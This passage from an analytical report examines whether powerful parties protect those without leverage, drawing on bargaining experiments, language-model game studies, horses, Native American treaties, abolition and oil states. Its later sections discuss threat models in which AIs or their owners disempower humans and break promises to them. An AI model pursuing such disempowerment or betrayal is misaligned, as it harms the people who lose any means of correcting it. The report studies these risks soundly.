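| Middle of the table (splitting) | 59.56 | €3.24 | €2.38 |
| Recipient's side (taking) | 64.11 | €2.87 | €2.56 |

Recipients got almost a third more when the chips started on their side. Leliveld offers two explanations. People dislike losing what they regard as theirs, which would make students in the giving version hold on to their chips, and people are reluctant to harm one person for another's benefit. A third, more selfish possibility is that the students expected recipients to defend "their" chips by rejecting low offers.

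List's and Leliveld's findings don't conflict. List gave dictators an extra option, while Leliveld described the same options to students in different ways. Both findings suggest that people hesitate to take what they regard as someone else's. That hesitation does little to protect those whom the strong don't regard as owning anything, such as Hume's weak creatures and most animals.

### Varying the power to punish

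*Expectations and Fairness in a Modified Ultimatum Game* (Suleiman, 1996) varies the responder's power between that of the ultimatum game and that of the dictator game. If the responder rejects an offer, each player receives a fraction λ of their proposed share. (Suleiman writes δ, which this report uses for the continuation probability.) The game is an ultimatum game when λ is 0 and a dictator game when λ is 1. The responder's veto power is 1 − λ, the share of the money that a rejection destroys.

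Take a proposer who wants to keep 80 out of 100 and offer 20. If the responder rejects, the proposer still gets 80λ. When ρ is the probability of rejection, the proposer can therefore expect

80(1 − ρ) + 80λρ = 80[1 − ρ(1 − λ)].

An equal split that the responder is sure to accept earns the proposer 50. The greedy offer earns less than that only if ρ, the chance of rejection, is greater than 0.375/(1 − λ). That means a chance above 37.5% in the ultimatum game, where λ is 0, and above 56% when λ is one-third. When λ is two-thirds, the proposer gets 53.3 even if rejection is certain, so the responder can't make the equal split more profitable. Similarly, a weaker party in a repeated game is unprotected when its capacity to retaliate is too small.

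If proposers cared only about this calculation, they would offer less as λ rose and nothing when it reached 1. In *Why do people veto?*, Güth and Kovács (2000) report that Suleiman found offers were on average 50% higher where responders had at least 80% of full veto power than where they had 20% or none. But responders with no veto power received better offers than those with 20%, and dictators gave away 28% on average.

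Handgraaf, van Dijk and colleagues (2008), in *Less power or powerless?*, found the same pattern in a modified ultimatum game. Proposers offered less as the balance of power moved in their favour, but offered more when the recipient had no power at all. The researchers' explanation is that proposers saw the situation differently when the recipient was powerless, and felt a social responsibility that they didn't feel towards a weak recipient.

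Güth and Kovács suggest a related explanation for Suleiman's result, that giving the recipient a little veto power may crowd out the proposer's own generosity. The proposer may feel entitled to bargain hard against a recipient whose veto is weak, because that recipient is an opponent but not a dangerous one. When the recipient has no veto, the proposer has nobody to bargain against and instead considers what a decent person would give.

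If the pattern holds outside the laboratory, a party that is losing power may be treated worst just before it has none left. A union that can still call a small strike might get less consideration than workers who cannot strike at all. That is a large conclusion to draw from students dividing small sums, so it matters whether other experiments also find that treatment improves once a party has no power.

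### Looking for the rise again

Güth and Kovács did not find it in their February 2000 experiment with 80 students at the University of Debrecen in Hungary, half of them proposers and half responders. Each pair had 3,000 forints to divide, about $12 at the time, and everyone played twice with different partners. The table lists the average first-round offers and the chance of rejection that would make an equal split more profitable than offering 20%.

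| λ | Responder's veto power | Chance of rejection that deters a 20% offer | Average offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Full | Above 37.5% | 36% |
| 1/3 | Two-thirds | Above 56% | 28% |
| 2/3 | One-third | None is enough | 25% |
| 1 | None | None is enough | 12% |

Offers fell all the way down. The second round gave almost identical figures.

The rules may explain the difference. Responders started with 1,500 forints of their own, which they could use to buy veto power at a randomly drawn price. Those without a veto still had this money. Proposers may have taken it into account, and if it is included, the average dictator left the responder with about 40% of the total. Güth and Kovács also suggest that proposers may care less about people whose weakness is probably their own choice. Every proposer also wrote down offers for all four levels of power, which may have encouraged them to think that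 power ought to decide the offer.

Responders in Debrecen cared less about the strength of their veto than the theory predicts. On average they bid 613 forints for the weakest version and 381 for the strongest. Among those who bid anything, the lowest acceptable offer barely varied with the veto's strength, averaging between 41% and 44% of the sum. As λ rises, the responder's loss and the proposer's loss shrink in the same proportion, so a responder who wants a greedy proposer to lose four times as much as they do can achieve this at any λ below 1.

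van Dijk, Makagonova and colleagues (2017), in *Deterrence-based trust in bargaining*, used the same scale of power in a trust game. One player could divide 20 chips or hand the decision to a second player, who would then have 60 chips to divide. In the experiment on the second player's behaviour, 156 students at Leiden learned that the first player had trusted them. On average they gave the first player 27.83 chips when a rejection would destroy everything, 25.43 when it would destroy half, and 27.67 when it would change nothing.

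Van Dijk also worked on the 2008 experiment, and although these results have the same dip in the middle, the differences were not statistically significant. The results also aren't a clean test of powerlessness, because the first player could do nothing more but had already done the second player a favour, and repaying a favour is reciprocity. Every student received a flat €3.50 at the end, so generosity cost them nothing. Forsythe and colleagues had found that dictators gave more when the money was only hypothetical.

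The students' reported motives are more informative. Avoiding a rejection mattered much less to them when it would have no effect (an average score of 3.10) than when it would destroy everything (4.88), yet they gave the same amount. Fear of rejection had weakened as a motive, and something else, probably a preference for equal shares strengthened by gratitude, was enough to make up for it.

Güth and Huck (1997), in *From Ultimatum Bargaining to Dictatorship*, had participants play four games that varied whose payoff a responder's rejection cancelled. Offers were most generous when a rejection cancelled only the proposer's payoff, so responders could punish for free. Offers were lower in the ultimatum game, where a rejection cancels both payoffs, and lower still in the dictator game, where responders cannot reject. They were lowest in the impunity game, where responders could cancel only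 their own payoff.

Responders in the impunity game can reject an offer, but this harms only themselves, so they have no more power over the proposer than recipients in the dictator game do. They still received worse offers than those recipients. Giving people a useless choice seems to reduce the sense that someone has to look after them, because the proposer can tell himself that they were free to refuse.

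In Fellner and Güth's *What limits escalation?* (2003), a rejection left the proposer with a share λ of the planned payoff and the responder with 1 − λ. When λ was high, a rejection therefore cost the proposer little and the responder a lot. Proposers became greedier as λ rose, although responders often rejected greedy offers regardless of the cost to themselves.

The experiments are strong evidence that proposers offer less as a weak party's ability to punish declines. There is weaker evidence that offers rise again when the weak party has little or no such ability. Suleiman and the 2008 experiment found this rise, and Güth and Huck found something similar, but the Debrecen experiment shows that it can disappear under different rules.

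### How far a sense of responsibility goes

A feeling of responsibility would be a good replacement for reciprocity if it reliably appeared whenever one side lost all its power, but there are reasons to doubt that it does.

Powerful people may feel more responsible for the powerless if they see them as their own people. *The interplay between social identification and social power within groups* reports a study of leaders and an experiment. Among people who identified strongly with their shared group, those with power felt more responsibility than those without it. By that account, a manager who identifies with the company feels responsible for its staff, while a conqueror has much less reason to feel responsible for the conquered, or a farmer for livestock.

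Power may also reduce compassion. In *Power, distress, and compassion*, pairs of participants told each other face to face about experiences that had made them suffer. Those with a higher sense of power felt less distress and less compassion, though they read the other person's emotions just as accurately. The researchers think powerful people were less motivated to bond with the speaker.

Culture seems to matter less, at least in the countries researchers have compared. Scientific American's *The surprising role of fairness in economic decision making* describes results from seven countries on "noblesse oblige", the idea that high rank brings obligations. Participants in Japan and Singapore, where people accept hierarchy more readily, were as likely to show it as those in Australia, Canada, Germany, Britain and the United States.

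Recipients in the 2008 experiment didn't expect better offers when they had no power, and they preferred having more power to having less. In van Dijk and colleagues' experiment with 84 students as first players, 81% trusted their partner when they could destroy everything by rejecting the partner's offer, and only 50% did when they would have no say. With no say, they expected to receive 16 of the 60 chips, far fewer than the 28 that students gave in the group's other experiment.

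People with little power sometimes lie to protect themselves. In *Power and deception in ultimatum bargaining*, recipients deceived the proposer more often when they had less power, because they worried about receiving a low offer.

Their pessimism is sometimes unjustified, but people can also be too optimistic. The responders in Debrecen expected dictators to offer them 34% and got 12%. After a first round in which they could see how dictators behaved, they still expected 29% and got 11%.

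The recipients in all these games were also people, usually fellow students in the same building, who could have been dividing the money if the experimenters had assigned the roles differently. That makes it easier to imagine being in their place than in the place of a shrimp or a person born in 2300.

### Leaving something for later groups

Oliver Hauser, David Rand and colleagues came closer to the case of future people in *Cooperating with the future* (2014). Successive groups of participants drew on the same resource, and each group could take everything or leave enough for the resource to recover. Later groups could not reward or punish earlier ones, so a group always earned the most by taking everything.

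When individuals made their own decisions, a minority took far more than the pool could sustain, and this was almost always enough to destroy it.

For example, suppose five people share a pool of 100 units, each can take up to 20, and the pool refills for the next group only if at least half is left. The sustainable amount is 10 each. If four people take 10 and one takes 20, the total is 60 and the next group gets nothing. To prevent this, the other four would have to take only 7.5 each, without knowing whether that was necessary.

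Suppose each person has a 30% chance of taking 20 and otherwise takes 10. The probability that nobody in a group takes 20 is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so about five groups out of six destroy the pool even though 70% of people are willing to preserve it.

Voting changed the outcome because everyone in the group received the median of the amounts that members proposed. In the example, three people who propose 10 outvote two who propose 20. The pool survives whenever a majority want it to, which happens in about 84% of groups drawn from the same population.

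In the experiment, voting groups consistently sustained the resource. Hauser and Rand's team says this was because the majority could restrain the minority, and because people who were willing to hold back only if others did no longer had to worry that their sacrifice would be wasted. But when some members could ignore the vote, the resource did not last. In the five-person example, two members outside the vote could together take 40 units, leaving the other three little more than 3 units each if they wanted to save the pool.

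The players who preserved the pool did so for strangers who could never repay them. The vote stopped the most selfish members from deciding for everyone else, but it did not give the players a reason to care about those strangers, and a group whose members all wanted to empty the pool could have voted to do so. Institutions like this one can therefore protect parties who cannot reciprocate if most voters already care about them a little.

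The cost was also small and easy to understand. Each player gave up about half of a modest payment and could see exactly how much the next group needed. Climate policy or nuclear waste disposal requires sacrifices of uncertain size for people whose needs are much harder to predict.

### What language models do

Researchers have tested language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of human text, in many of the same games. The results are harder to interpret than those from people. A model's training text includes textbooks, papers and forum posts about the prisoner's dilemma and the ultimatum game, so an offer of 40% may simply copy what people do. Points in a game are also worth nothing to a model unless its developers reward it for them during training. Generous behaviour may also arise because developers train their models to be helpful and considerate.

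In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Elif Akata, Eric Schulz and colleagues had several models play short repeated games against each other and against simple programmed strategies. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, did well in games that rewarded self-interest. In the prisoner's dilemma it played the Grim strategy, never cooperating again after its partner defected once. It became more forgiving when the researchers gave it more information about the other player.

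Either payoffs or imitation could have produced that behaviour. One way to find out which is to change the incentives and see whether the behaviour changes with them. Against a Grim player with Axelrod's payoffs, a model that responds to incentives should cooperate when the chance of another round is 90% and defect when it is 25%, because the threshold for cooperating is 50%. A model repeating a familiar lesson about tit for tat would do much the same in both cases. If the number of rounds is fixed and known, a model that reasons backward from the end should defect from the start.

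In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in evolutionary tournaments against classic strategies. They varied the chance of another round, partly to make memorised answers less useful. Google's Gemini models exploited opponents that kept cooperating and retaliated against those that defected. OpenAI's models remained highly cooperative even in tournaments where this was disastrous for them. Anthropic's Claude was the quickest to restore cooperation after a betrayal.

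The Gemini result is the most relevant to powerless parties, because Gemini treated unconditional cooperators as the theory says a self-interested player should. The other two firms' models behaved differently under the same payoffs, so payoffs alone can't explain the difference, and training probably accounts for much of the rest. The models also wrote reasons for their moves, mentioning how long the game might last and what the opponent was likely to do. Those reasons are suggestive, but they may not describe what actually produced the moves.

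Reasoning seems to affect how much language models cooperate. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado compared ordinary models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o with "reasoning" models such as its o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. They used six games, including the dictator game, the prisoner's dilemma and the ultimatum game. The reasoning models consistently cooperated less, and they were also less willing to pay to punish others for behaving badly.

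Less giving hurts weak people who depend on generosity, and less punishment hurts those who depend on a third party to defend them. Perhaps ordinary models reproduce the generous answers common in human text, and longer reasoning moves them towards the answer in a game theory textbook. But the textbook is human text too, so a model that works out that keeping everything maximises its points may only be identifying the kind of question, rather than trying to maximise its points.

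Suleiman's game would help distinguish these possibilities because it has no single well-known answer. A model that maximized only its own payoff and predicted that responders would act like people would lower its offers as rejection became less damaging, and offer nothing at a λ of 1. A model that imitated people would still offer something at a λ of 1, and might offer more than it did at 0.8. Researchers could also disguise the game as an ordinary task, such as dividing a budget between two departments, only one of which can appeal.

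These studies tested older models than the ones people use now, and successive models from the same company can behave very differently. The results are therefore stronger evidence that training and reasoning can change how a model treats a defenceless partner than evidence of how any current model would behave.

Tests involving animals remove the incentive entirely. *What do Large Language Models Say About Animals?* (2025), by Arturs Kanepajs and colleagues, presents AnimalHarmBench, a set of questions about the treatment of animals, some taken from Reddit and others written for the benchmark. Other language models judge whether each answer would tend to increase or reduce harm. Scores differed significantly between leading models, kinds of animal and kinds of situation.

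A model gains nothing by recommending a crueller trap, so these differences can't come from calculating that it is profitable to harm an animal that can't retaliate. They more likely reflect attitudes in the training text, where people write about cats and reptiles quite differently, and whatever the developers added. An AI agent managing a farm with instructions to cut feed costs would be in a different position, because the animals' welfare would compete with its goal.

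## The historical record of parties without leverage

In the experiments, a person without power stood to lose a few euros. The historical cases involve land, freedom and life, which makes them more relevant, but nobody assigned power at random, so other causes are harder to rule out.

### Horses and farmed animals

American farms had almost 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and fewer than 3.4 million in 1958, according to *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a US Department of Agriculture report. Tractors replaced them. American farms had about 246,000 tractors in 1920 and nearly 4.7 million in 1954, according to Southeast AgNet (2026), a farming news service. For some jobs, a tractor cut operating costs per acre by up to half.

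Owners lost their selfish reason to look after a working horse once a tractor did its job. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that the horse couldn't opt out, so it had never been party to a bargain.

Many of the animals became pet food. Csorba's tables show that federally inspected plants slaughtered about 19,000 horses and mules for animal food in 1940 and more than 357,000 in 1952. From 1940 to 1958 they slaughtered about 3.4 million, while the number on farms fell by about 11 million. Presumably many of the others died of age or illness and their owners didn't replace them.

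Owners also gave up their animals more slowly than a strict calculation would predict. In 1956, about two-thirds of the farms that still worked horses or mules used them on fewer than ten days a year. About 15% of the animals did no farm work at all, though people rode some of them. Habit, affection or cheap pasture could each explain this. Horses still have practical and leisure uses in the United States, according to Farmer Mac's *“Pasture” Prime?* (2025), so most of those alive today are probably kept because people enjoy them.

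The census figures show how many horses people wanted to keep, not how well the horses lived. A horse that is never born doesn't suffer, and a riding horse today may have a better life than a mule that pulled a plough in 1920. The case supports the narrow claim that upkeep based on usefulness ends when the usefulness does.

Farmed animals have remained useful to people. According to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, people now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, mostly chickens, compared with fewer than 10 billion in the early 1960s. Farmers typically send chickens bred for meat to slaughter at about six weeks old.

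Demand for farmed animals has made them numerous without protecting them, because they can't withhold what people want from them. Neither horses, which lost their value to people, nor chickens, which kept it, could bargain over how people treated them.

### Treaties with Native American nations

Native American nations had leverage at first. Commonplace, an online history journal, notes in a review of Colin Calloway's book on Indian treaties that the Iroquois still held great power in colonial America and asserted their own interests in negotiations. According to Plains Humanities, neither colonising power was strong enough to defeat the Indians, so treaties were the practical alternative. In the 1780s, the United States Army evicted settlers from land that treaties guaranteed to the tribes, because the government feared a war. More settlers came anyway, and by 1786 several nations had formed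 an alliance against them.

After 1812 the population balance shifted in favour of the settlers. In *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, Spirling (2014) summarises his study of about 600 treaties signed between 1784 and 1911. He used software to compare their language and place each one on a scale of harshness. The terms became harsher from the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger and the tribes weaker.

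This matches what the repeated-game model predicts for a party that is losing its power to retaliate. But as American power increased in the 1820s, cotton growing was also spreading across the South, which made the land more valuable to the people who wanted it.

Spirling found little change after 1871, when the president lost the right to negotiate treaties and the House of Representatives gained more say. He concludes that particular institutions make little difference to the weaker party when the other side has overwhelming power. This conclusion seems too broad, because the reform only changed who negotiated for the United States and gave the tribes no new way to enforce anything. Congress also agreed in 1871 to honour about 368 treaties it had already ratified, according to American Indian magazine's *1871*.

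The United States did not honour all of its treaties with Native nations. In the 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie, it reserved the Black Hills for the Lakota. Prospectors found gold there in 1874, and the government took the hills in 1877. Plains Humanities lists the surrender of the hills among those that officials obtained through fraud and duress.

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* describes the Europeans in such cases as being on the last round of the game. Their reputation was already blemished, and they expected no retaliation that mattered. The Lakota fit this only roughly, since they and their allies had destroyed much of George Custer's cavalry regiment in 1876. They could still hurt the United States, but not enough to outweigh the gains from a gold rush. Their power to retaliate was shrinking while the reward for betraying them grew, so the case can't show which mattered more.

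The United States has kept some promises. Under the 1794 Treaty of Canandaigua, it still sends cloth to the Six Nations of the Iroquois every year, which costs little. The same treaty promised the Seneca, one of the six, that the United States would never disturb them on their land. That promise was more expensive to keep, and the government broke it in the 1960s by flooding about 10,000 acres of Seneca land behind the Kinzua Dam.

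Courts later enforced some expensive promises too. In 1974 a federal judge ruled that treaties from the 1850s entitled tribes in western Washington to as much as half of the salmon catch. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million for the Black Hills, which the Lakota have refused because they want the land. By then, nobody had to fear a war with either group. The treaties still gave courts something to enforce, but the tribes depended on other people being willing to enforce it.

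### Laws against cruelty to animals

Laws protecting animals would be hard to explain if people protected the powerless only for selfish reasons. In 1641 the Massachusetts Bay colony forbade cruelty to animals "usually kept for man's use". In 1822 Britain's Parliament made cruelly beating or ill-treating a horse, cow or sheep punishable by a fine of up to £5 or up to three months in prison. An 1835 act extended protection to dogs and banned bull-baiting and cockfighting.

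These laws passed because animals had powerful allies. William Wilberforce and Thomas Fowell Buxton, two leaders of the parliamentary campaign against slavery, helped found the Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals in 1824, and its inspectors brought offenders to court. The animals could do nothing for these allies in return, so the allies had other reasons to help. Some argued, as Carruthers later did, that cruelty to animals leads to cruelty to people. Others pitied the animals.

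The laws mostly restrained people with less power than the legislators. They fined cart drivers and closed cockpits, while fox hunting with hounds, a sport of the landowning class, remained legal in England until 2005. Animals have the least legal protection where their suffering is most profitable. Many American states exempt customary farming practices from their cruelty laws, and the federal law on humane slaughter does not cover chickens, which make up the great majority of the land animals Americans eat. An ally who sacrifices little for a cause may abandon it when it requires more, so a case that required a large sacrifice is a better test.

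### Britain and the slave trade

Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807, and in 1833 Parliament voted to free the slaves in its colonies. Britain also tried for decades to stop other countries' ships from carrying slaves. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, call this the most expensive international moral effort in modern history.

Britain had a lot to lose. Its ships carried 52% of the slaves taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and in 1805–06 its colonies grew 55% of the world's sugar. By 1850 they grew 15%. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the campaign cost about 5,000 British lives, mainly through disease, and an average of 1.78% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. (The items in their table add up to 1.95%, and match the printed total only without the line for reduced exports to West Africa.)

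The historian Alan Lester objects to how people use this figure. Campaigners for a naval memorial have claimed that the anti-slavery squadron alone cost Britain 2% of its income, but the navy, diplomats and courts together account for only 0.05 of the 1.78 percentage points. Compensation to slave owners accounts for another 0.09. Most of the rest is income that Britain would have earned by continuing to trade in slaves and the goods they produced.

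Lester is right about the squadron, but for the argument about reciprocity, the total should include the forgone income, because it is what a stronger party gives up when it stops exploiting a weaker one. It is also the least certain part of the estimate, since it depends on how the slave economy would have grown without the ban.

Kaufmann and Pape trace the motive for abolition mainly to Protestant Dissenters, members of churches outside the Church of England. The Dissenters saw slavery as part of the same corruption that oppressed them at home, where the law barred them from universities and many public offices. Many also believed that God would punish England for the sin. In a 1783 pamphlet, Quakers asked whether so great an iniquity could go unpunished. These abolitionists acted partly from pity and partly because they expected God to retaliate on the slaves' behalf. Their belief gave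 the slaves a kind of capacity to retaliate, but only in dealings with people who shared it.

British abolitionists needed votes as well as conviction. In 1791–92 they presented Parliament with 519 petitions bearing about 390,000 signatures, but few of the signatories could vote, and only about thirty members of the House of Commons were firmly committed. Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 partly because conservatives wanted to look responsive to the public and found abolition an easier concession than widening the vote. After Parliament widened the vote in 1832, Dissenters made up about 21% of the electorate and often held the balance between the two main parties. Kaufmann and Pape judge that without such favourable politics, Britain would almost certainly not have paid so much to suppress the slave trade.

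Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) gives principle a larger role. It reports a study by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan of parliamentary votes on whether to end the naval patrols, which brought Britain no direct economic benefit. They found that ideology was the main factor in support for keeping the patrols. The two accounts are compatible if allies supplied the power and acted out of conviction.

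Even so, the government compensated the slave owners, who had the leverage to block or delay emancipation. It paid them £20 million, about 5% of a year's national output. The more than 800,000 slaves received no compensation, and most had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838.

The slaves had some leverage, so abolition is not a clear case of kindness to people who had none. Haiti's slaves overthrew their masters in a revolt that began in 1791, and tens of thousands rebelled in Jamaica at the end of 1831. In 1832 Buxton warned the Commons that if slavery continued there would be civil war in the colonies.

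The patrols freed only a minority of captives. According to The Conversation, the navy released nearly 200,000 of the estimated 3.2 million people whom slavers took from West Africa between 1808 and 1863. Boston Review credits the international courts that judged captured ships with freeing almost 80,000 people. The trade to Brazil ended only after Brazil began to enforce its own ban in the 1850s, and *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* (2012) argues that Brazilian politics mattered as much as British force in ending it.

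Abolitionists also faced weaker opponents than defenders of Native American land did. Planters and merchants with West Indian interests had between 12 and 19 reliable votes in the Commons in 1833. American settlers who wanted tribal land were numerous, and many could vote. How many people profited from exploitation may explain why powerful allies prevailed for enslaved people but mostly failed for Native Americans.

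### Votes and the threat of revolt

Most people today rely on their votes for protection, and one explanation of how people won the vote is that they frightened their rulers. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson developed this explanation in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). They wanted to explain why a rich elite would give up political power when it could buy off the poor with bread or money.

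They answer that the elite can't make a believable promise. Suppose a revolt would leave the poor better off by 3 units a year. In a year when the poor can revolt, the elite will give them up to 10 units to prevent it, but in other years it will give them nothing. If the poor can revolt every second year, they can expect an average of 5 units a year, and they accept the payments. If they can revolt only one year in ten, they can expect an average of 1 unit a year, so they will revolt while they have the chance unless the elite offers something that lasts, such as the vote.

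In this model, a group with permanent leverage can secure regular payments without democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this is why Germany, with its well-organised labour movement, built a welfare state before it became a full democracy. A group whose leverage is rare and temporary has to use it to secure a lasting institution while the leverage lasts.

Britain fits fairly well with the idea that rulers extend voting rights to avoid revolt. It widened the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and Earl Grey, the prime minister behind the first reform, said he wanted to prevent a revolution. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015) tested this idea by comparing places within England. Farm labourers in some areas had rioted and destroyed machinery before the 1831 election, and pro-reform politicians did better where riots had happened nearby.

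There are other explanations for the extension of the vote. Parties competed for new supporters, and Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico (2004) argue that many in the elite wanted a larger electorate because it would push politicians away from patronage and towards useful public services. The threat of revolt also does little to explain why women got the vote. New Zealand granted it in 1893, when no one feared that women would seize power.

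A group keeps the vote only if someone defends its right to vote. After the Civil War, federal troops protected Black men's right to vote in the American South, but that protection ended in the 1870s. Southern states later introduced literacy tests and poll taxes, and white officials and mobs kept most Black men from voting. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904, although the constitutional amendment that guaranteed their right to vote remained in force.

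### Oil income

If rulers grant rights because they need or fear their people, a ruler who can rely on oil revenue should grant fewer. Michael Ross tested this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries that depended more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences, and the pattern extended beyond the Middle East. He suggested that oil lets governments keep taxes low and buy support, pays for larger security forces, and brings in wealth without the social changes that usually come with industry.

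Later researchers disagreed about the cause. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found that a country didn't generally become less democratic as its oil income grew. Countries that were already authoritarian may have been more likely to depend on oil because they had not developed other industries. Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that the effect appears only after the 1970s, when governments took over oil fields that foreign companies had controlled. Before then, much of the money never reached the ruler. The evidence therefore supports a modest effect under particular conditions better than a general law.

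Rulers of oil states also differ greatly in how they treat their people. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays on AI and political power, quotes a comparison by political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and in both countries one man had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109.

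Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. Oman's sultan faced a serious rebellion in the southern province of Dhofar until the mid-1970s, and expanding public services helped him stay in power. He hardly needed his people's taxes, but they still had leverage because they could rebel.

Norway protects its citizens through an oil fund worth more than $300,000 per person and a democracy that predates the oil and decides how to spend the money. But oil provides only about 30% of Norway's state revenue, according to *The Intelligence Curse*, compared with 75% in Saudi Arabia. Norway still depends on taxing its people, so its example doesn't show that democracy would survive if the government needed nothing from them.

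### How far the cases can be trusted

People who write about powerless groups choose examples that suit their argument. Broken treaties are famous, but a strong state that quietly pays what it owes a weak neighbour gets little attention. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* uses the treaties to support a prediction of betrayal, but concedes in footnotes that Europeans mostly kept some of their deals and that many rulers have generously rewarded foreign supporters. Kaufmann and Pape chose Britain because it was the most expensive case of its kind, and they found only one case that clearly qualified. Their example shows that costly help is possible, but not how often it happens.

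A fairer test would start from a complete list of agreements between unequal parties, record how the balance of power changed after each one, and count how many the stronger side kept. Spirling's collection comes closest, but it covers the wording of treaties, and a treaty can have mild terms that the stronger side ignores. The United States is also a party to every treaty in it, so it can't be used to separate the effect of power from anything peculiar to that country. For horses and chickens there is no comparison group, because no farmer has ever dealt with animals that could bargain for better terms.

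The best evidence comes from comparisons that hold most things equal, such as neighbouring English districts with and without riots. These comparisons mostly measure whether a threat improves treatment, so they are less useful for predicting what happens to people who can't threaten anyone.

### States that no longer need workers

Drago and Laine predict that AI will leave most people without leverage. They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits and because they can vote rulers out or rebel. An AI that does every job better and more cheaply would remove the first reason. Governments would collect their money from AI companies, as oil states collect it from wells, and would gain nothing by paying for schools. Drago and Laine expect this to be worse than dependence on oil, because oil wells still need workers and oil runs out.

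*The Intelligence Curse* also gives reasons to doubt that the threat of revolt would save people, as it may have done in Oman. Surveillance could find rebels early, and armed drones could replace soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. The paper therefore recommends strong democratic institutions and an economy that keeps human labour at its centre.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues more broadly that people could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state even without a sudden advance in AI or an openly hostile AI. Each of these systems currently serves people partly because it needs them to take part, and replacing them removes that pressure. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume AI progress will continue without interruption.

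The historical record partly supports this. People stopped providing for horses when they no longer needed their work, and treaty terms worsened as the tribes weakened. But horses had no vote or property, and people will have both when AI begins to replace them. The evidence from oil states is too weak to support the comparison with AI, because researchers still dispute how much oil harms democracy, and no oil state has replaced its soldiers and officials.

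Drago and Laine's account of why governments care about their citizens doesn't fully explain public pensions. Rich democracies spend roughly 8% of national income on pensions for people who mostly won't work again. A government that calculated returns the way an oil state does would cut this spending first.

Some people who expect AI to replace most workers take comfort from the example of retired people, who live on savings, investments and government payments. The law protects what retired people own although nobody needs their labour. Any single person is also far weaker than everyone else combined, yet most people don't fear that their neighbours will unite to rob them. On this view, people could own land and shares in an AI economy and live well on the income.

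The example is weaker than it looks because pensioners have some leverage. They vote in large numbers, they have children of working age, and the workers who pay for them expect to be old one day. A lone individual is safe for a similar reason, since the police and judges who protect him also rely on the law for their own protection. These protections might not hold if AIs, or a few owners of AIs, enforced the law and had no prospect of needing it themselves. The Lakota had a treaty and Louisiana's Black voters had a constitutional amendment, but neither helped while the people in charge of enforcing it preferred to ignore it.

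Law can delay a betrayal or make it harder, and the salmon ruling shows that an old legal right can regain its force. But legal protection depends on whether someone with power still wants to uphold it. People who expect to lose their leverage would therefore do better to use it early to build lasting institutions, as the poor do in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, and to keep some control over whoever enforces them.

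If those institutions failed, people would depend on generosity. Foreign aid is a rough guide to how much rich societies give to people who can't vote in their elections or threaten them. Kaufmann and Pape calculate that between 1975 and 1996 rich countries gave an average of 0.23% of national income in untied aid, meaning aid that recipients need not spend on the donor's goods. Norway, the most generous, gave about 0.81%. If the owners of an AI economy shared 0.23% of its output equally among everyone else, the economy would have to grow more than 400-fold before those people received today's average income. At Norway's rate, the figure is more than 120-fold. Owners might well be more generous to their fellow citizens than governments have been to foreigners.

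## The argument that trade will not protect people from powerful AI

Foreign aid gives some idea of how human owners of an AI economy might treat everyone else, but the AIs could end up with the power instead. People would then depend on AIs that are stronger than them and might share none of their feelings. Some optimists expect the AIs to develop morals of their own, and others expect them to find trade with people profitable.

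### Machines with a conscience

Hall (2000), in *Ethics for Machines*, compares moral codes to languages. He thinks people are born ready to learn a code, and that codes evolve because societies with good ones grow, conquer others or win imitators. A code is useful in situations like the prisoner's dilemma. Hall expects the ethics of machines to evolve in the same way. There would be many societies of AIs, and most would die off because poor ethics made them waste too much time fighting, while those that happened to acquire sound rules would prosper.

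Hall doesn't want to wait for this. He thinks machines will soon be more intelligent than people, and that people should give them a conscience before then. He advises against simply programming them to treat humans as a special case, because smarter machines would find a loophole or reprogram themselves.

Hall's mechanism explains why AIs might need rules for dealing with one another, but not why those rules would cover people. He says moral codes tend to include more outsiders over time because larger groups gain from trade and security, but only where pressures such as competition for resources are not too great. An AI society that wanted people's land and had no use for the people would have little reason to include them. Hall also accepts that workable codes can set different duties towards fellows and strangers, and mentions slavery as a common historical practice. Voss, in *Critique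 of Josh Hall's 'Ethics for Machines'*, objects that Hall never clearly defines or justifies the "group dynamism" by which he judges a code. By that standard, a society of AIs that thrived on land taken from humans could have a good code.

In a talk also called *Ethics for Machines*, Hall argues that agents do better the further ahead they plan. Early chess programs sometimes took a pawn with the queen because they didn't look far enough ahead to see that they would lose the queen on the next move. Planning further ahead is like having a higher δ, which protects only partners who can retaliate.

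In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his book *Beyond AI*, Hall argues that people became morally better as they became smarter, and that AIs, free of our animal heritage, will become better still. If so, people would be safe even with nothing to trade. But we have seen only one species make this kind of progress, and it may not happen in minds with a different origin.

### A market that includes AIs

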